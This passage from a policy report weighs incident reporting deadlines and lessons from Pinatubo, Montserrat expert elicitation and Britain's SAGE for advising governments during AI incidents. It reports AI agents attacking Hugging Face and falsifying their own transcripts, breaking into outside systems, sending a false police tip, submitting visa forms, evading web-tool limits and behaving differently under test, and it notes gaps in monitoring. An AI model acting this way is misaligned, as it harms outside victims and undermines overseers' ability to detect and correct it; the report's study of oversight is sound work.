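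These laws cover very little of what has happened so far. California counts a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, and New York and Illinois use essentially the same definition. California officials said that the Hugging Face attack fell below this threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. Fischer and Presta found that no breakout had clearly met it. In November, California officials proposed adding emergency shutdowns and independent monitors in the laboratories (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Policy can still work on short timelines*).

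The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Commission's code of practice, which most of the leading developers have signed, sets deadlines of two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. OpenAI notified the AI Office about the Hugging Face break-in, but whether it had to is disputed. The Act's definition of a serious incident doesn't clearly include such a break-in, and the Commission's guidance that cybersecurity breaches count isn't binding.

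If all these rules had applied to OpenAI and it had used the full time allowed, each report would have reached officials after the decisions on which they might have wanted advice. OpenAI found its role on 20 July. A 72-hour limit would have expired on 23 July, by which time OpenAI had shut down most of the work using the research model's family. The EU's five days would have ended on 25 July, the day OpenAI stopped all use of the model. California's 15 days would have run until 4 August, three days after the METR and Redwood researchers sent OpenAI their first draft.

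These deadlines are reasonable enough for their main purpose, which is to give regulators a reliable account, because a company needs a few days to write one. Advisers need a much cruder report sooner, perhaps a phone call in the first hour to say that an agent has escaped and nobody knows how far it has got.

### Event, detection and notice

All of these deadlines run from when a company discovers an incident or becomes aware of it. Anthropic's disclosures in October 2026 illustrate how much can happen before then. Hoefer uses them to distinguish when an event happened, when it was detected, and when those affected were notified.

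One of Anthropic's models sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website on 18 July. *AI-generated homicide tip to Philadelphia police went to spam folder* (Wilson, 2026) reports where the tip ended up, and the police therefore had little chance of noticing anything odd. Anthropic detected the episode in late September and told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*. The model also submitted one visa form in May and 19 in August. Anthropic found them in late September and contacted the State Department on 8 October.

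| Event | When it happened (2026) | When the developer detected it | When it told those affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic model breaks into an outside system during a security test | January | August | By 9 September |
| Anthropic model submits a visa form | May | Late September | 8 October |
| OpenAI agent enters the Medicare portal | 18 June | August | 10 September |
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | From 9 July | 20 July | 20 July |
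| Anthropic model sends the false police tip | 18 July | Late September | 7 October |
| Anthropic model submits 19 more visa forms | August | Late September | 8 October |

The police learned of the incident after 81 days, and Anthropic itself did not know about it for more than two months of that time. The police complained about the delay in both detecting and reporting it. Once Anthropic knew, it took a week or two to tell them, which is slow but would probably have met a 15-day deadline. Even a law requiring notice on the day of detection would have left most of the delay in place.

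Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the October cases into four kinds: running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, getting around restrictions on data, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on a web tool. Anthropic judged them much less serious than its earlier break-ins, with minimal real-world effects. That seems fair for the case of the incomplete visa form. But the delay had nothing to do with how mild the cases were, and Anthropic's January break-in, one of the serious ones, took seven months to come to light.

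Anthropic missed that break-in when it first scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have reached the internet. That scan found three incidents but left out a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. Staff came across the set in August while gathering material to share with METR, and it contained the break-in, a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and used a model to review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, but found nothing else as serious. So preparing records for an outside group exposed a gap in the company's own search before the outsiders had read anything.

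Searches of this kind find old incidents. To catch new ones, Anthropic has built a classifier that looks for models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly reaching the internet. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. That could cut the time to detect a break-in from months to minutes. It might help less in a case like the police tip, if the model was allowed to use the web and did the wrong thing there.

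### Inside the companies

Developers have the fastest written rules. OpenAI's escalation rules, written after the July incident, allow 30 minutes for notification and a pause. They would probably have prevented much of the damage inside OpenAI's own systems on 19 July, when responders took more than five hours to begin stopping the test. They might not have helped with the 27 June alert, because they depend on somebody recognising that an alert is serious.

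OpenAI also has a Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that reviews risks and makes recommendations to the company's leaders. It is the closest thing in the industry to an advisory panel. Unlike the members of any government panel, its members already know the models and can examine the evidence immediately, but the group isn't independent of the company.

The other leading developers publish a good deal, but little of it concerns the first hours of an incident. Anthropic issues a safety document with each new model and a risk report every three to six months, and now also publishes separate reports on misbehaviour. In September, OpenAI introduced a framework for reporting misalignment and disclosed six more incidents (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*). Google's record is weaker. According to Fischer and Presta, after its Gemini model hacked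 three companies during an outside laboratory's test, Google took nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

No leading developer appears to have published a standing arrangement for bringing in outside scientists during an incident. A chief executive could phone METR's researchers tonight, which is probably the quickest route to independent advice currently available anywhere, but it depends on the chief executive wanting that advice. In July OpenAI did want outside researchers, and they still started nine days after the company found out what its agents had done.

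## How do volcano observatories turn uncertain signs into advice within hours?

Volcanologists can advise officials within hours because they have done most of the work beforehand. By the time a volcano turns dangerous, they usually have instruments on its slopes, a resident team that reads them every day, and a scale of alert levels that civil authorities have based their plans on. A country that lacks staff or equipment can ask for a team from abroad.

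Part of this arrangement grew out of the 1985 disaster at Nevado del Ruiz, a Colombian volcano. It became restless in December 1984, when the country had no formal programme for monitoring volcanoes. Scientists installed seismometers, which record earthquakes, in July 1985 and finished a hazard map in October. The volcano erupted on 13 November, and mudflows killed more than 23,000 people in and around the town of Armero. The warnings had not spread widely and people did not act on them quickly, according to the US Geological Survey (USGS) in *U.S. Volcano Disaster Assistance Program in 26th Year*.

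In 1986 the USGS and USAID, the American aid agency, created the Volcano Disaster Assistance Program, a small team of specialists with equipment ready to fly. The team works alongside local scientists when a country asks for help. According to the USGS, the team and local scientists had already improved monitoring and set up warnings at another Colombian volcano, Nevado del Huila, when it erupted in 2007 and 2008, and people left the valleys before the mudflows arrived.

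### Pinatubo, 1991

Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines had been quiet for about 500 years, and nobody had ever monitored it. Many people living nearby did not believe it was a volcano. In August 1990 a Catholic nun who worked with the Aeta people on its slopes reported rumbling and a landslide, and the Philippine Institute of Volcanology and Seismology (PHIVOLCS) told officials that the volcano was not the cause. On 2 April 1991 small explosions opened new steam vents, and the next day she went to the institute to report them.

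This time PHIVOLCS set up a portable seismograph, which recorded about 500 earthquakes. Its scientists could not tell whether magma was moving or underground water was only boiling, but they recommended evacuating every village within 10 km of the summit. About 5,000 people moved into camps. This account comes from *Eruption Hazard Assessments and Warnings*, by team members Punongbayan, Newhall and colleagues.

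PHIVOLCS also asked for the American specialists, who took two weeks to get permission to come. USAID suspected the USGS of using the emergency to pay for research, and changed its mind only after calls and cables from the American ambassador, according to *Volcanic Risk Mitigation that Could Have Been Derailed but Wasn't* (Newhall, 2021). Three scientists landed on 23 April. The team moved into Clark, an American air base beside the volcano, and by 7 May its instruments were locating earthquakes almost as they happened.

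The scientists then tried to rule out other explanations for the earthquakes. If an ordinary fault or boiling groundwater had caused them, the volcano would have released little sulphur dioxide. Boiling groundwater would also have caused only shallow earthquakes. On 13 May the team measured the gas from a helicopter and found that the volcano was releasing about 500 tonnes a day. The amount rose tenfold over the next two weeks, and they concluded that magma was rising. The conclusion was right, but they later realised that groundwater boiling away could also have explained the increase, so their evidence was weaker than they had thought.

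They also needed to know how big an eruption might be. Geologists spent an hour or two a day collecting charcoal from old deposits and flew it to a laboratory in Virginia, which dated it within a week. The dates suggested a large eruption every 500 to 1,000 years. The team could tell officials that it did not know whether Pinatubo would erupt, but that any eruption would almost certainly be large. The team had a hazard map ready by 23 May.

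On 13 May PHIVOLCS introduced five alert levels. Each had criteria that scientists could observe, such as the type of earthquake, and a sentence on what might follow. Civil defence officials and the American and Philippine armed forces drew up contingency plans loosely tied to the levels.

| Level | Published meaning | Declared (1991) | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No eruption imminent | Not used before the eruption | – |
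| 2 | Magma probably involved; could eventually lead to an eruption | 13 May | Officials began contingency plans |
| 3 | Eruption possible within two weeks | 5 June | About 10,000 Aetas moved into camps |
| 4 | Eruption possible within 24 hours | 7 June | One province ordered evacuation to 20 km on its side |
| 5 | Eruption in progress | 9 June | PHIVOLCS extended the 20 km zone to all sides; 14,500 people left Clark the next day |

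Large explosions began on 12 June, and the main eruption, one of the biggest of the century, came on 15 June. PHIVOLCS widened the evacuation zone to 30 km on 14 June and to 40 km during the eruption itself. More than 60,000 people had fled, and the team estimated that over 20,000 of them would otherwise have died. Punongbayan and colleagues put the deaths at 200 to 300, and Newhall later put them at about 400. Most of the dead were killed when roofs collapsed under ash soaked by a typhoon. The team had marked ash on its map but treated it more as a nuisance than a deadly hazard.

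Once the signs became clear, PHIVOLCS raised the alert from level 3 to level 5 in four days. The decisions were less orderly than they look in the table. The team considered raising the level on 3 June but waited, because the volcano had been "teasing" it for weeks. PHIVOLCS went to level 5 after a mistaken report of a pyroclastic flow (a fast avalanche of hot gas and ash), and some of the scientists thought the move premature. Newhall credits the institute's director, Raymundo Punongbayan, with taking a personal risk, since a Philippine weather forecaster had lost his job over a smaller error.

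The warnings also did not reach everyone. *People's Response to Eruption Warning*, by Tayag, Insauriga and colleagues, surveyed 234 people after the eruption and found that 29% had learned of the danger only when they saw the explosions of 12 June.

Punongbayan and colleagues concluded that they should have worried less about overstating the danger and more about speeding up the evacuation. That conclusion is natural after an eruption. But according to Newhall, the magma could have stalled at any time until the end of May, and the same advice would then have looked like an expensive mistake, as it did after Guadeloupe was evacuated in 1976.

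### What the alert levels got wrong

The scientists meant "eruption possible within 2 weeks" as a description of how restless the volcano was. Newspapers and the public first took it as a forecast of an eruption in two weeks, and later as a forecast of one within two weeks. One military commander thought level 4 gave him 24 hours to evacuate the base. After a day at level 4 without an explosion, reporters complained that the prediction was wrong.

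Level 5 caused a different problem because it was meant for large explosions but its definition left out those words. When lava began to pile up quietly in the crater in July 1992, that counted as an eruption, and PHIVOLCS kept the level at 5 for months while residents could see nothing happening. The agency probably lost some of the trust it had earned. In December 1992 it rewrote the scale, replacing "24 hours" with "hours to days" and reserving level 5 for large explosions.

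Two features worked better. Only the director of PHIVOLCS could set the level, although his scientists were spread over three places. The team also had to wait a week before lowering level 4 to 3, and 72 hours before lowering 3 to 2. These waits mattered because a quiet volcano may be about to explode. Earthquakes often fade when magma is close to the surface because it no longer has to break rock. Sulphur dioxide can also drop before an eruption, as it did sharply at Pinatubo around the start of June, and scientists now regard that drop as a warning sign.

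### Event trees

On 17 May the team showed civil defence and air base commanders an event tree, a diagram that splits a forecast into a chain of smaller questions. Each branch has a probability, given that the earlier branches have happened, and multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the chance of the outcome at its end.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that scientists see an 80% chance that magma is involved, a 50% chance that it then reaches the surface, a 60% chance that the eruption is large and a 30% chance that hot ash reaches the base. The overall chance of ash reaching the base is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.3, or about 7%. If a gas measurement then confirms that magma is involved, the 80% becomes 100% and the overall chance rises to 9%, without anyone having to redo the other estimates.

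The tree showed the commanders where the scientists were unsure. But Punongbayan and colleagues worried that its subjective numbers made the team seem to understand the volcano better than it did, and they never learned whether anyone used the numbers.

### Montserrat and Cooke's classical model

The Soufrière Hills volcano on the Caribbean island of Montserrat erupted in July 1995 after about 400 years of quiet. According to *Risk assessment at the Soufrière Hills volcano, Montserrat* (Aspinall, Sparks and Wadge, 2009), the eruption lasted for years, killed 21 people, and led to the evacuation of about 60% of the island. The scientists had plenty of instruments but disagreed about what would happen next. Within weeks they became the first to use structured expert elicitation during an eruption. This is a fixed procedure for obtaining probabilities from several experts and combining them.

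They chose the classical model, which Roger Cooke and colleagues developed at Delft University of Technology. It gives more say to experts who do well on a test. Aspinall (2006), in *Structured Elicitation of Expert Judgment for Probabilistic Hazard and Risk Assessment*, who helped to bring the method to Montserrat, explains the steps:

1. **Test questions.** A facilitator asks about quantities in the experts' field whose true values the experts do not know. For each, an expert gives a middle estimate, a low value with a 5% chance that the truth lies below it, and a high value with a 5% chance that the truth lies above it.
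2. **Calibration score.** The facilitator checks how often the truth fell where the expert expected. Over many questions, about 5% of true values should fall below the low value, 45% between low and middle, 45% between middle and high, and 5% above the high value. The score is the probability that a mismatch at least as large as the expert's would arise by chance.
3. **Information score.** This rewards narrow ranges. The facilitator compares each expert's answers with a spread of probability over the whole plausible range.
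4. **Weight.** The facilitator multiplies the two scores.
5. **Cut-off.** Anyone whose calibration falls below a chosen threshold gets a weight of zero.
6. **Combination.** The facilitator averages the experts' answers to the real question, using the weights.

To compute the calibration score, the facilitator first measures the mismatch I = Σ s ln(s/p), where p is the expected share of true values in each of the four intervals and s is the observed share. With N test questions, the score is 1 − F(2NI), where F is the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

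On ten questions, an expert whose ranges contain all ten true values, five on each side of the middle estimates, gets a calibration score of about 0.55. An expert whose ranges miss six, three at each end, with the other four evenly split, scores about 0.002. Calibration scores often differ this much between experts, whereas information scores rarely differ by more than a factor of three, so an expert can't make up for poor calibration by sounding certain.

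Here is an invented example with three experts and a cut-off of 0.01:

| Expert | Calibration | Information | Product | Final weight | Chance of eruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.89 | 10% |
| B | 0.05 | 1.5 | 0.075 | 0.11 | 40% |
| C | 0.001 | 2.5 | 0.0025 | 0 | 80% |

Expert C falls below the cut-off. The products for A and B add up to 0.675, so A's weight is 0.6 / 0.675, or 0.89, and B's is 0.075 / 0.675, or 0.11. The combined chance of eruption is 0.89 × 10% + 0.11 × 40%, or about 13%. The plain average of all three experts' estimates is 43%.

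The cut-off matters little here, since the answer would have been about 14% if C had kept a weight. Nearly all the difference comes from calibration. The choice of method could decide whether an official who would evacuate at 20% orders an evacuation, because the plain average would lead to one and the weighted average would not. C may also be the only one who has noticed something important, so the official ought to see the individual answers as well as the combined figure.

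Besides removing poor judges, the cut-off helps ensure that experts get their highest expected score in the long run only by stating what they believe. The theory requires a cut-off but doesn't determine its level. The people who run an elicitation often make the weights less unequal too. Under the strictest setting, the highest weight among Montserrat's scientists was 48,000 times the lowest, and a gentler setting reduced that ratio to 27.

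Nearly all of the more than 70 scientists and technical staff who have worked at the Montserrat observatory took part in elicitations. Aspinall counts this among the method's main advantages, because local technicians often knew the eruption better than visiting scientists but would have been ignored in a normal hierarchy. Participants also gave their answers semi-confidentially, which made it easier to state an unpopular view.

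The volcano was still hard to predict. The Montserrat Volcano Observatory's *Overview of the Eruption at Soufriere Hills Volcano, Montserrat*, a March 1997 review that drew on 15 scientists, called the method experimental. The scientists had earlier put the chance of a significant explosion at 10%, and they did not recognise that one was building up in September 1996. Their mean estimate of the eruption's duration was 2.4 years, which the observatory warned readers not to take literally. The eruption was still going in 2009.

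The elicitations mostly produced forecasts for the next six or twelve months. A chief scientist on duty gave the authorities hour-by-hour advice, using the experts' probabilities as one source among several. Aspinall estimates that an elicitation usually takes each expert between a few hours and a week, although volcanologists have done it faster. So the quick advice at volcanoes has come from alert levels and a person authorised to change them, while elicitation has been more useful for the longer-term question of which areas are safe to live in.

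### Does weighting the experts help?

There is a good case for testing experts. Colson and Cooke report in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* that fewer than a third of individual experts were statistically accurate in 33 studies that used the classical model between 2006 and 2015. It is less clear that the test should determine how much weight each expert's judgment gets.

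Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, compared weighted and plain averages in the same 33 studies. Weighted averages did better in 32 when tested on the questions used to set the weights, which is an easy test. Colson and Cooke then set the weights with 80% of the questions and tested on the other 20%. Weighted averages did better in 26 studies, which would happen about once in a thousand times if the two methods were equally good. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, extended the comparison to 49 studies, and weighted averages did better in 42.

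On the questions held back, the weighted combinations beat the plain averages because their ranges were much narrower. They were slightly less well calibrated, scoring 0.43 against 0.54, so a decision-maker in an emergency might reasonably prefer the plain averages' wider but slightly more reliable ranges.

Other researchers have been less convinced. Robert Clemen found that weighting did better in only nine of 14 studies, which could have been chance. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng found a significant advantage in 28 studies but none in 40. All three researchers removed one question at a time and predicted its answer using weights calculated from the rest. Colson and Cooke reply that this is unfair to weighting, because removing a question that an expert got wrong raises that expert's weight in the prediction for that same question. Their reply is sound, but Cooke invented the method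 and is an author of both of the favourable comparisons. In *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, Hanea, McBride and colleagues describe the merits of weighting as still in dispute.

Researchers also rarely learn the answers to the real questions, so they can check the method only on the test questions. No statistical method can fix this. The test questions have to resemble the real ones closely enough for skill to carry over.

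A simpler improvement with better support is to ask experts for ranges and combine them properly, which a panel can do without test questions. Cooke and colleagues found that averaging the experts' best guesses, as most panels would, gave errors 1.65 times as large as the weighted combination did and 1.46 times as large as an unweighted combination of the experts' full ranges did. Most of the gain therefore came from using the ranges rather than from weighting the experts.

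### Professional conduct

The International Association of Volcanology and Chemistry of the Earth's Interior (IAVCEI), the volcanologists' professional body, published advice on conduct during crises in 1999. Much of it concerns friction between scientists. It encourages them to share data, argue out their differences within the team, speak to the public with one voice, and work through the local observatory when they come from abroad. An IAVCEI task group published guidelines on scientists' roles and responsibilities in 2016, after the trial of Italian scientists over the L'Aquila earthquake had made many scientists more aware of their legal risks.

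An episode at Pinatubo shows why the advice about outsiders matters. On 19 May 1991 a colleague overseas, who had analysed some early earthquake recordings for the team, faxed his view that the swarm was "not very dangerous". The team set his interpretation aside because they had gas measurements that he lacked. Punongbayan and colleagues thought the fax could have been disastrous without the additional data, since people in the Philippines often defer to foreign experts. His judgement was reasonable given his partial evidence, and an AI researcher who saw a few leaked transcripts during an incident could easily make the same mistake, probably with a larger audience.

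When a team gives a single message, it can hide disagreement among its members. Elicitation helps because the team can report one result and still record how far they differed.

### What carries over to AI

Time is the biggest difference between volcanic crises and AI incidents. Pinatubo's main eruption came 74 days after the first explosions, and the clearest signs came in the last ten. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face for about five days. At Pinatubo there was enough time for the Americans to lose two weeks to approvals, but a team that took that long to reach an AI developer would arrive after the incident was over. METR and Redwood's researchers took nine days. An AI version of the Volcano Disaster Assistance Program would therefore need its permissions signed in advance. Its store of equipment would be software for searching transcripts and enough computing power to run it.

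AI also has few base rates, meaning records of how often something has happened before. The Pinatubo team faced a similar problem, since no one had monitored that volcano before or any eruption that large, but it still estimated a rough base rate from old charcoal left by past eruptions. AI developers have a similar record in their stored transcripts. But Pinatubo's past eruptions came from the same volcano, while developers often replace their models, and a new model may not behave like the old one.

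PHIVOLCS, the Philippine volcanology agency, could read its own seismographs on the mountain without anyone's permission. In an AI incident, the developer usually owns the monitoring tools, and no network of outside monitors exists. The closest substitute is probably the victim's own records. A panel with access to both these records and the developer's logs could check one against the other, as volcanologists check earthquake readings against gas measurements.

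Unlike magma, AI models may also behave differently when they detect a test, and OpenAI's agents falsified some of their own transcripts. A log that shows no activity could mean that an agent has stopped, that it has moved somewhere without logging, or that someone has switched off the wrong monitor. Volcanologists' rule of waiting before lowering an alert is even more useful here, but an agent could remain inactive for longer than any fixed waiting period, so somebody would also have to look for it outside the developer's systems.

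AI advisers have an easier job in one respect. Volcanologists can't stop an eruption, so they can only recommend moving people, which is expensive and can be dangerous. Stopping an AI test is less disruptive, which is a reason to act on weaker evidence than would justify evacuating an air base.

Alert levels look like the easiest part of the observatories' practice to copy. Developers still lack a common severity scale, and the mistakes made at Pinatubo suggest how to write one. Each level should rest on something engineers can observe, such as an agent sending traffic outside its test environment, and its definition should make clear whether the level describes the present or is a forecast. The scale also needs one person to set the level and a written rule for lowering it.

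### Test questions for AI experts

The Montserrat scientists wrote their test questions in a hurry. They wanted to test judgement about hazards rather than scholarship, so they asked, for example, what percentage of volcano deaths worldwide came from pyroclastic flows and how much a well-known evacuation had cost.

AI experts could answer similar questions about past incidents, such as how many hours a company took to contain an escaped agent. Unpublished incidents would work better than famous ones, if companies agreed to give the facilitator a few figures. Anyone who has read about the Hugging Face attack may remember how many agents joined it, and the test would then measure memory.

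AI models offer a better source of questions, which volcanologists lack because they can't rerun an eruption. A government testing institute could run a model 1,000 times on a task it cannot complete and count how often it tried to get round its network restrictions. Experts would estimate the number before the institute revealed it. Other questions could cover how often a monitoring tool misses a planted attack, or how many of 200 transcripts contain a false account of what the agent did. The institute could produce as many new questions as it needed, whereas the studies in Colson and Cooke's comparison used between seven and 17 each.

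The institute could test experts when they joined a roster and keep the scores, as the Montserrat observatory did. During an incident, experts would then need to answer only questions about the incident. The scores would go out of date as models changed, so experts would have to retake the test with each new generation of models.

Even good test questions would leave two weaknesses. An expert who can predict how often models misbehave may be no better than anyone else at judging whether a particular agent has copied itself to a stranger's server. The test also can't detect a conflict of interest, because an expert who depends on the developer could answer every test question honestly, earn a high weight, and then understate the danger in the one answer that affects the company.

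## What did SAGE show in COVID-19 about advising a government in a crisis?

Unlike volcano observatories, which have their scientists and instruments in place before a crisis, Britain's Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) gathers its experts only once a crisis has started. In COVID-19 this worked better than one might expect, and the public inquiry praised the quality and speed of SAGE's advice. The inquiry also found that the government imposed its first lockdown a week too late. This was partly because the scientists were working from old data and did not know which measures ministers would consider.

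### How SAGE works

COBR, the emergency committee, activates SAGE. Under the UK Government's *SAGE Guidance* (2024), the chief scientific adviser can also call a "precautionary" meeting when a risk is growing but ministers have not yet convened COBR. The first COVID-19 meeting was precautionary.

In a health emergency the chief medical officer may co-chair SAGE with the chief scientific adviser, as Chris Whitty and Patrick Vallance did in 2020. Whitty had already co-chaired SAGE during the 2016 Zika epidemic and chaired it after the 2018 Novichok poisonings in Salisbury, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Transcript of Module 2 Public Hearing on 21 November 2023* (2023).

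*Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, the inquiry's second report (Hallett, 2025), describes how sub-groups did much of the detailed work. In one, SPI-M-O, modelling teams from several universities compared and challenged each other's results before passing them to SAGE. Another, SPI-B, advised on how people were likely to behave. NERVTAG, a separate health department committee, assessed the threat from the virus and took questions from SAGE.

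Scientists at a SAGE meeting debate the evidence, while observers from government departments listen, ask for clarification and report back. The secretariat then writes minutes as a consensus statement, which the chairs approve and circulate within government. According to the UK Government's *SAGE explainer* (2020), SAGE typically meets before COBR so that the chief scientific adviser can present its view there. During the pandemic, Vallance and Whitty handled all contact with decision-makers.

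Before COVID-19, COBR had activated SAGE for swine flu in 2009, the volcanic ash that grounded flights in 2010, the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011 and the Salisbury nerve agent attack in 2018. In the ash crisis, SAGE wrote scenarios for ministers to plan around. All of these emergencies were short and had a fairly clear end. In COVID-19, SAGE met 105 times between January 2020 and February 2022, and more than 350 scientists contributed, far more than its designers had planned for.

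### From the first meeting to the first lockdown

SAGE first met about the new virus on 22 January 2020. Ten experts attended in London and eight joined by phone. They included modellers, doctors, a psychologist and the government's chief vet. According to the *Precautionary SAGE 1 minutes* (2020), testing in Wuhan was overwhelmed, and China had recently changed its definition of a case, which made comparisons difficult. The experts thought it highly probable that each patient was infecting more than one other person, but they did not know whether people could pass on the virus before they had symptoms. They concluded that nobody could yet make a reliable worst-case estimate.

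SAGE still gave useful advice. Its members agreed with NERVTAG that screening travellers at airports was not worth doing, because temperature checks would miss many infected people and stop many healthy ones, and they said what kind of test would change their minds. They also set two triggers for reviewing the government's response: person-to-person spread outside China, or a severe confirmed case in Britain. They couldn't say whether they would need to meet again. The *SAGE 2 minutes* (2020) show that they met six days later, with a worst-case scenario, triggers for a change of approach and a timetable for future meetings on the agenda.

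Little happened in February, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry calls "a lost month". The government already knew that, in the worst case, up to 80% of the population would catch the virus, according to the chair's statement on the inquiry's *Module 2 Report*. But The Doctor, the British Medical Association's magazine, noted that Boris Johnson, the prime minister, did not chair a COBR meeting until 2 March. That was 40 days after SAGE first met.

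The scientists also made mistakes. Their early advice was to hold back restrictions until the spread was nearer its peak, according to the BBC's *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths*. Until mid-March, the plan was to adjust restrictions precisely enough to produce a manageable wave over the summer. Vallance later told the inquiry that scientists had been "wrong" to think this possible, the BBC reported. The inquiry found that containment had failed by 12 March but that the experts did not then advise a change of course, according to another BBC report.

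SAGE's worst error was to underestimate how fast the epidemic was growing. On 13 March it concluded that Britain had more cases than it had thought, because the data reaching its modellers were five to seven days old. According to its minutes, SAGE estimated on 16 March that cases were doubling every five to six days, and on 23 March that the number of patients in intensive care was doubling every three to four days. Cases that double every six days multiply by five in two weeks, while cases that double every three days multiply by 25. When cases double every three to four days, a modeller whose data are five to seven days old sees only between a fifth and a half of the true number.

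On 16 March SAGE advised more social distancing as soon as possible. The government introduced voluntary restrictions the same day and a mandatory lockdown a week later, so most of the lost time came before SAGE changed its advice.

John Edmunds, one of the modellers advising SAGE, told the inquiry that SPI-M-O was slow to model lockdowns in detail because he was not sure that such radical measures were politically acceptable. Ministers therefore lacked detailed advice on the policy they ended up choosing. Nobody had forbidden the modellers to work on lockdowns, and it might have been enough for a minister to tell them that all options were open.

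According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary*, modelling suggests that locking down a week earlier would have led to about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July 2020. The summary adds that earlier voluntary restrictions might have shortened the lockdown or made it unnecessary. The estimate of deaths depends on assumptions about how people would have behaved, but a week mattered so much because cases were doubling every few days.

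Heneghan and Jefferson (2025), in *Covid Inquiry Module 2 report published*, complained that the inquiry had not explored why advisers accepted assumptions that later proved wrong, such as those about transmission by people without symptoms. Carl Heneghan was one of the dissenting scientists Johnson consulted in September 2020, so he is hardly neutral, but the question is fair. The inquiry's chapter on scientific advice mostly covers how SAGE was organised, and deals much less with why so many good scientists made the same mistake.

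### Who asks the questions

In the first months, the secretariat that served COBR sent most of the requests for advice. Some questions were too detailed to answer from the evidence, and others were so vague that the scientists had to rewrite them first, which delayed the advice. Requests to model very specific policies overwhelmed SPI-M-O. Departments also sent requests straight to the sub-groups, sometimes with deadlines that Catherine Noakes, who chaired the group on how the virus spread in buildings and other environments, called almost impossible.

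Whitty told the inquiry that senior scientists and policymakers should have sorted the requests in one place from the start. The government set up something close to this in the summer of 2020, when officials began to screen and track requests. From December the head of the government's COVID-19 taskforce attended SAGE, and the scientists got a better idea of which policies were conceivable.

Information rarely came back to SAGE from ministers. Vallance and Whitty were careful not to tell SAGE what ministers had discussed, which helped keep politics out of the science but also left the scientists unable to tell which advice had been useful. James Rubin, who co-chaired SPI-B, said that advice often seemed to disappear into a black hole.

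In April 2020 newspapers reported that Dominic Cummings, Johnson's most senior political adviser, had been attending SAGE meetings. Critics feared that scientists would hold back unwelcome advice in front of him. Downing Street replied that he attended to understand the debate and only occasionally asked questions. The critics' worry is reasonable, since a powerful listener can influence a meeting without speaking, but there is more evidence that scientists knew too little about what the government wanted. Admitting an official observer who can explain the options, and recording their presence in the minutes, seems better than excluding everyone from government.

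### One agreed view

SAGE gives a single view because Deirdre Hine's review of the 2009 swine flu response recommended giving ministers one rounded statement of scientific advice. Whitty described this as a central view of what scientists understood at the time, along with the range of opinion where that mattered.

The minutes often left out the range of views. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist who worked on SPI-M-O, told the inquiry that minority views did not always reach ministers, and that hearing only one view would push them towards one set of policies. According to a submission published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), however, the process did not require anyone to suppress dissent, and many participants had described robust debate. Both accounts can be true, because people may argue freely in a meeting and the minutes may still omit the argument.

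Jonathan Van-Tam, then a deputy chief medical officer, made the best case for consensus. He argued that if advisers gave a prime minister several conflicting opinions, the prime minister would ask which one to believe, and a decision affecting the whole country would rest on one person's judgement. Whitty added that he and Vallance had described the range of opinion to ministers in person, but those descriptions helped only the people present.

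Hallett concluded that the consensus approach had worked and that recording every difference of opinion would have taken too long. But she wanted the minutes to include the group's confidence, the causes of any uncertainty and a range of options. SAGE had rated its confidence only occasionally, and Whitty agreed that it should have done so from the beginning. Under the current guidance, SAGE should report whether all, most, some or few experts agree, why they differ, and how uncertain they are.

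The scientists on Montserrat solved the same problem by recording each person's probabilities before combining them, which preserved the disagreements. SAGE could do this for its few most important numbers and still reach a consensus. If officials had seen several modellers' separate estimates of the doubling time in early March, with ranges, they would at least have known how much worse things might be.

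### Secrecy and Independent SAGE

For the first two months, the public could not read SAGE's advice or find out who was giving it. Vallance explained that SAGE normally published its advice after a crisis had ended, and that officials had been concerned about security and about ministers' freedom to consider options in private. He pushed for a change and later agreed that SAGE should have published from the beginning.

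The government released a first set of papers on 20 March 2020, the names of participants who agreed to be named on 4 May, and the minutes of all the meetings on 29 May. The minutes of the January meeting came out 128 days after the meeting. From then on, the government usually published within two weeks of a meeting. By 30 April 2021 it had released 684 papers and minutes, according to the UK Government's *Government response to Science and Technology Committee report*.

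David King, a former chief scientific adviser, set up Independent SAGE in the spring of 2020 because of this secrecy. Its members streamed their discussions of the evidence online, published reports and gave regular public briefings. Susan Michie, a psychologist who belonged to it and also advised SAGE through SPI-B, told the inquiry that the secrecy was the main reason it was formed.

Independent SAGE gave journalists and the public scientific critics they could question directly. It also campaigned for particular policies, most prominently for driving infections down to almost zero, whereas SAGE was meant to leave policy choices to ministers. The similar name probably made the two groups harder to tell apart. Independent SAGE's members lacked SAGE's access to unpublished data. If SAGE had published its minutes in January, King would have had much less reason to start a rival.

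Naming the advisers also had a drawback. Several suffered abuse and threats, and Whitty warned that publishing names could be a mistake if it endangered scientists or deterred the best ones from serving. He still thought publishing the advice itself should be the default.

### "Following the science"

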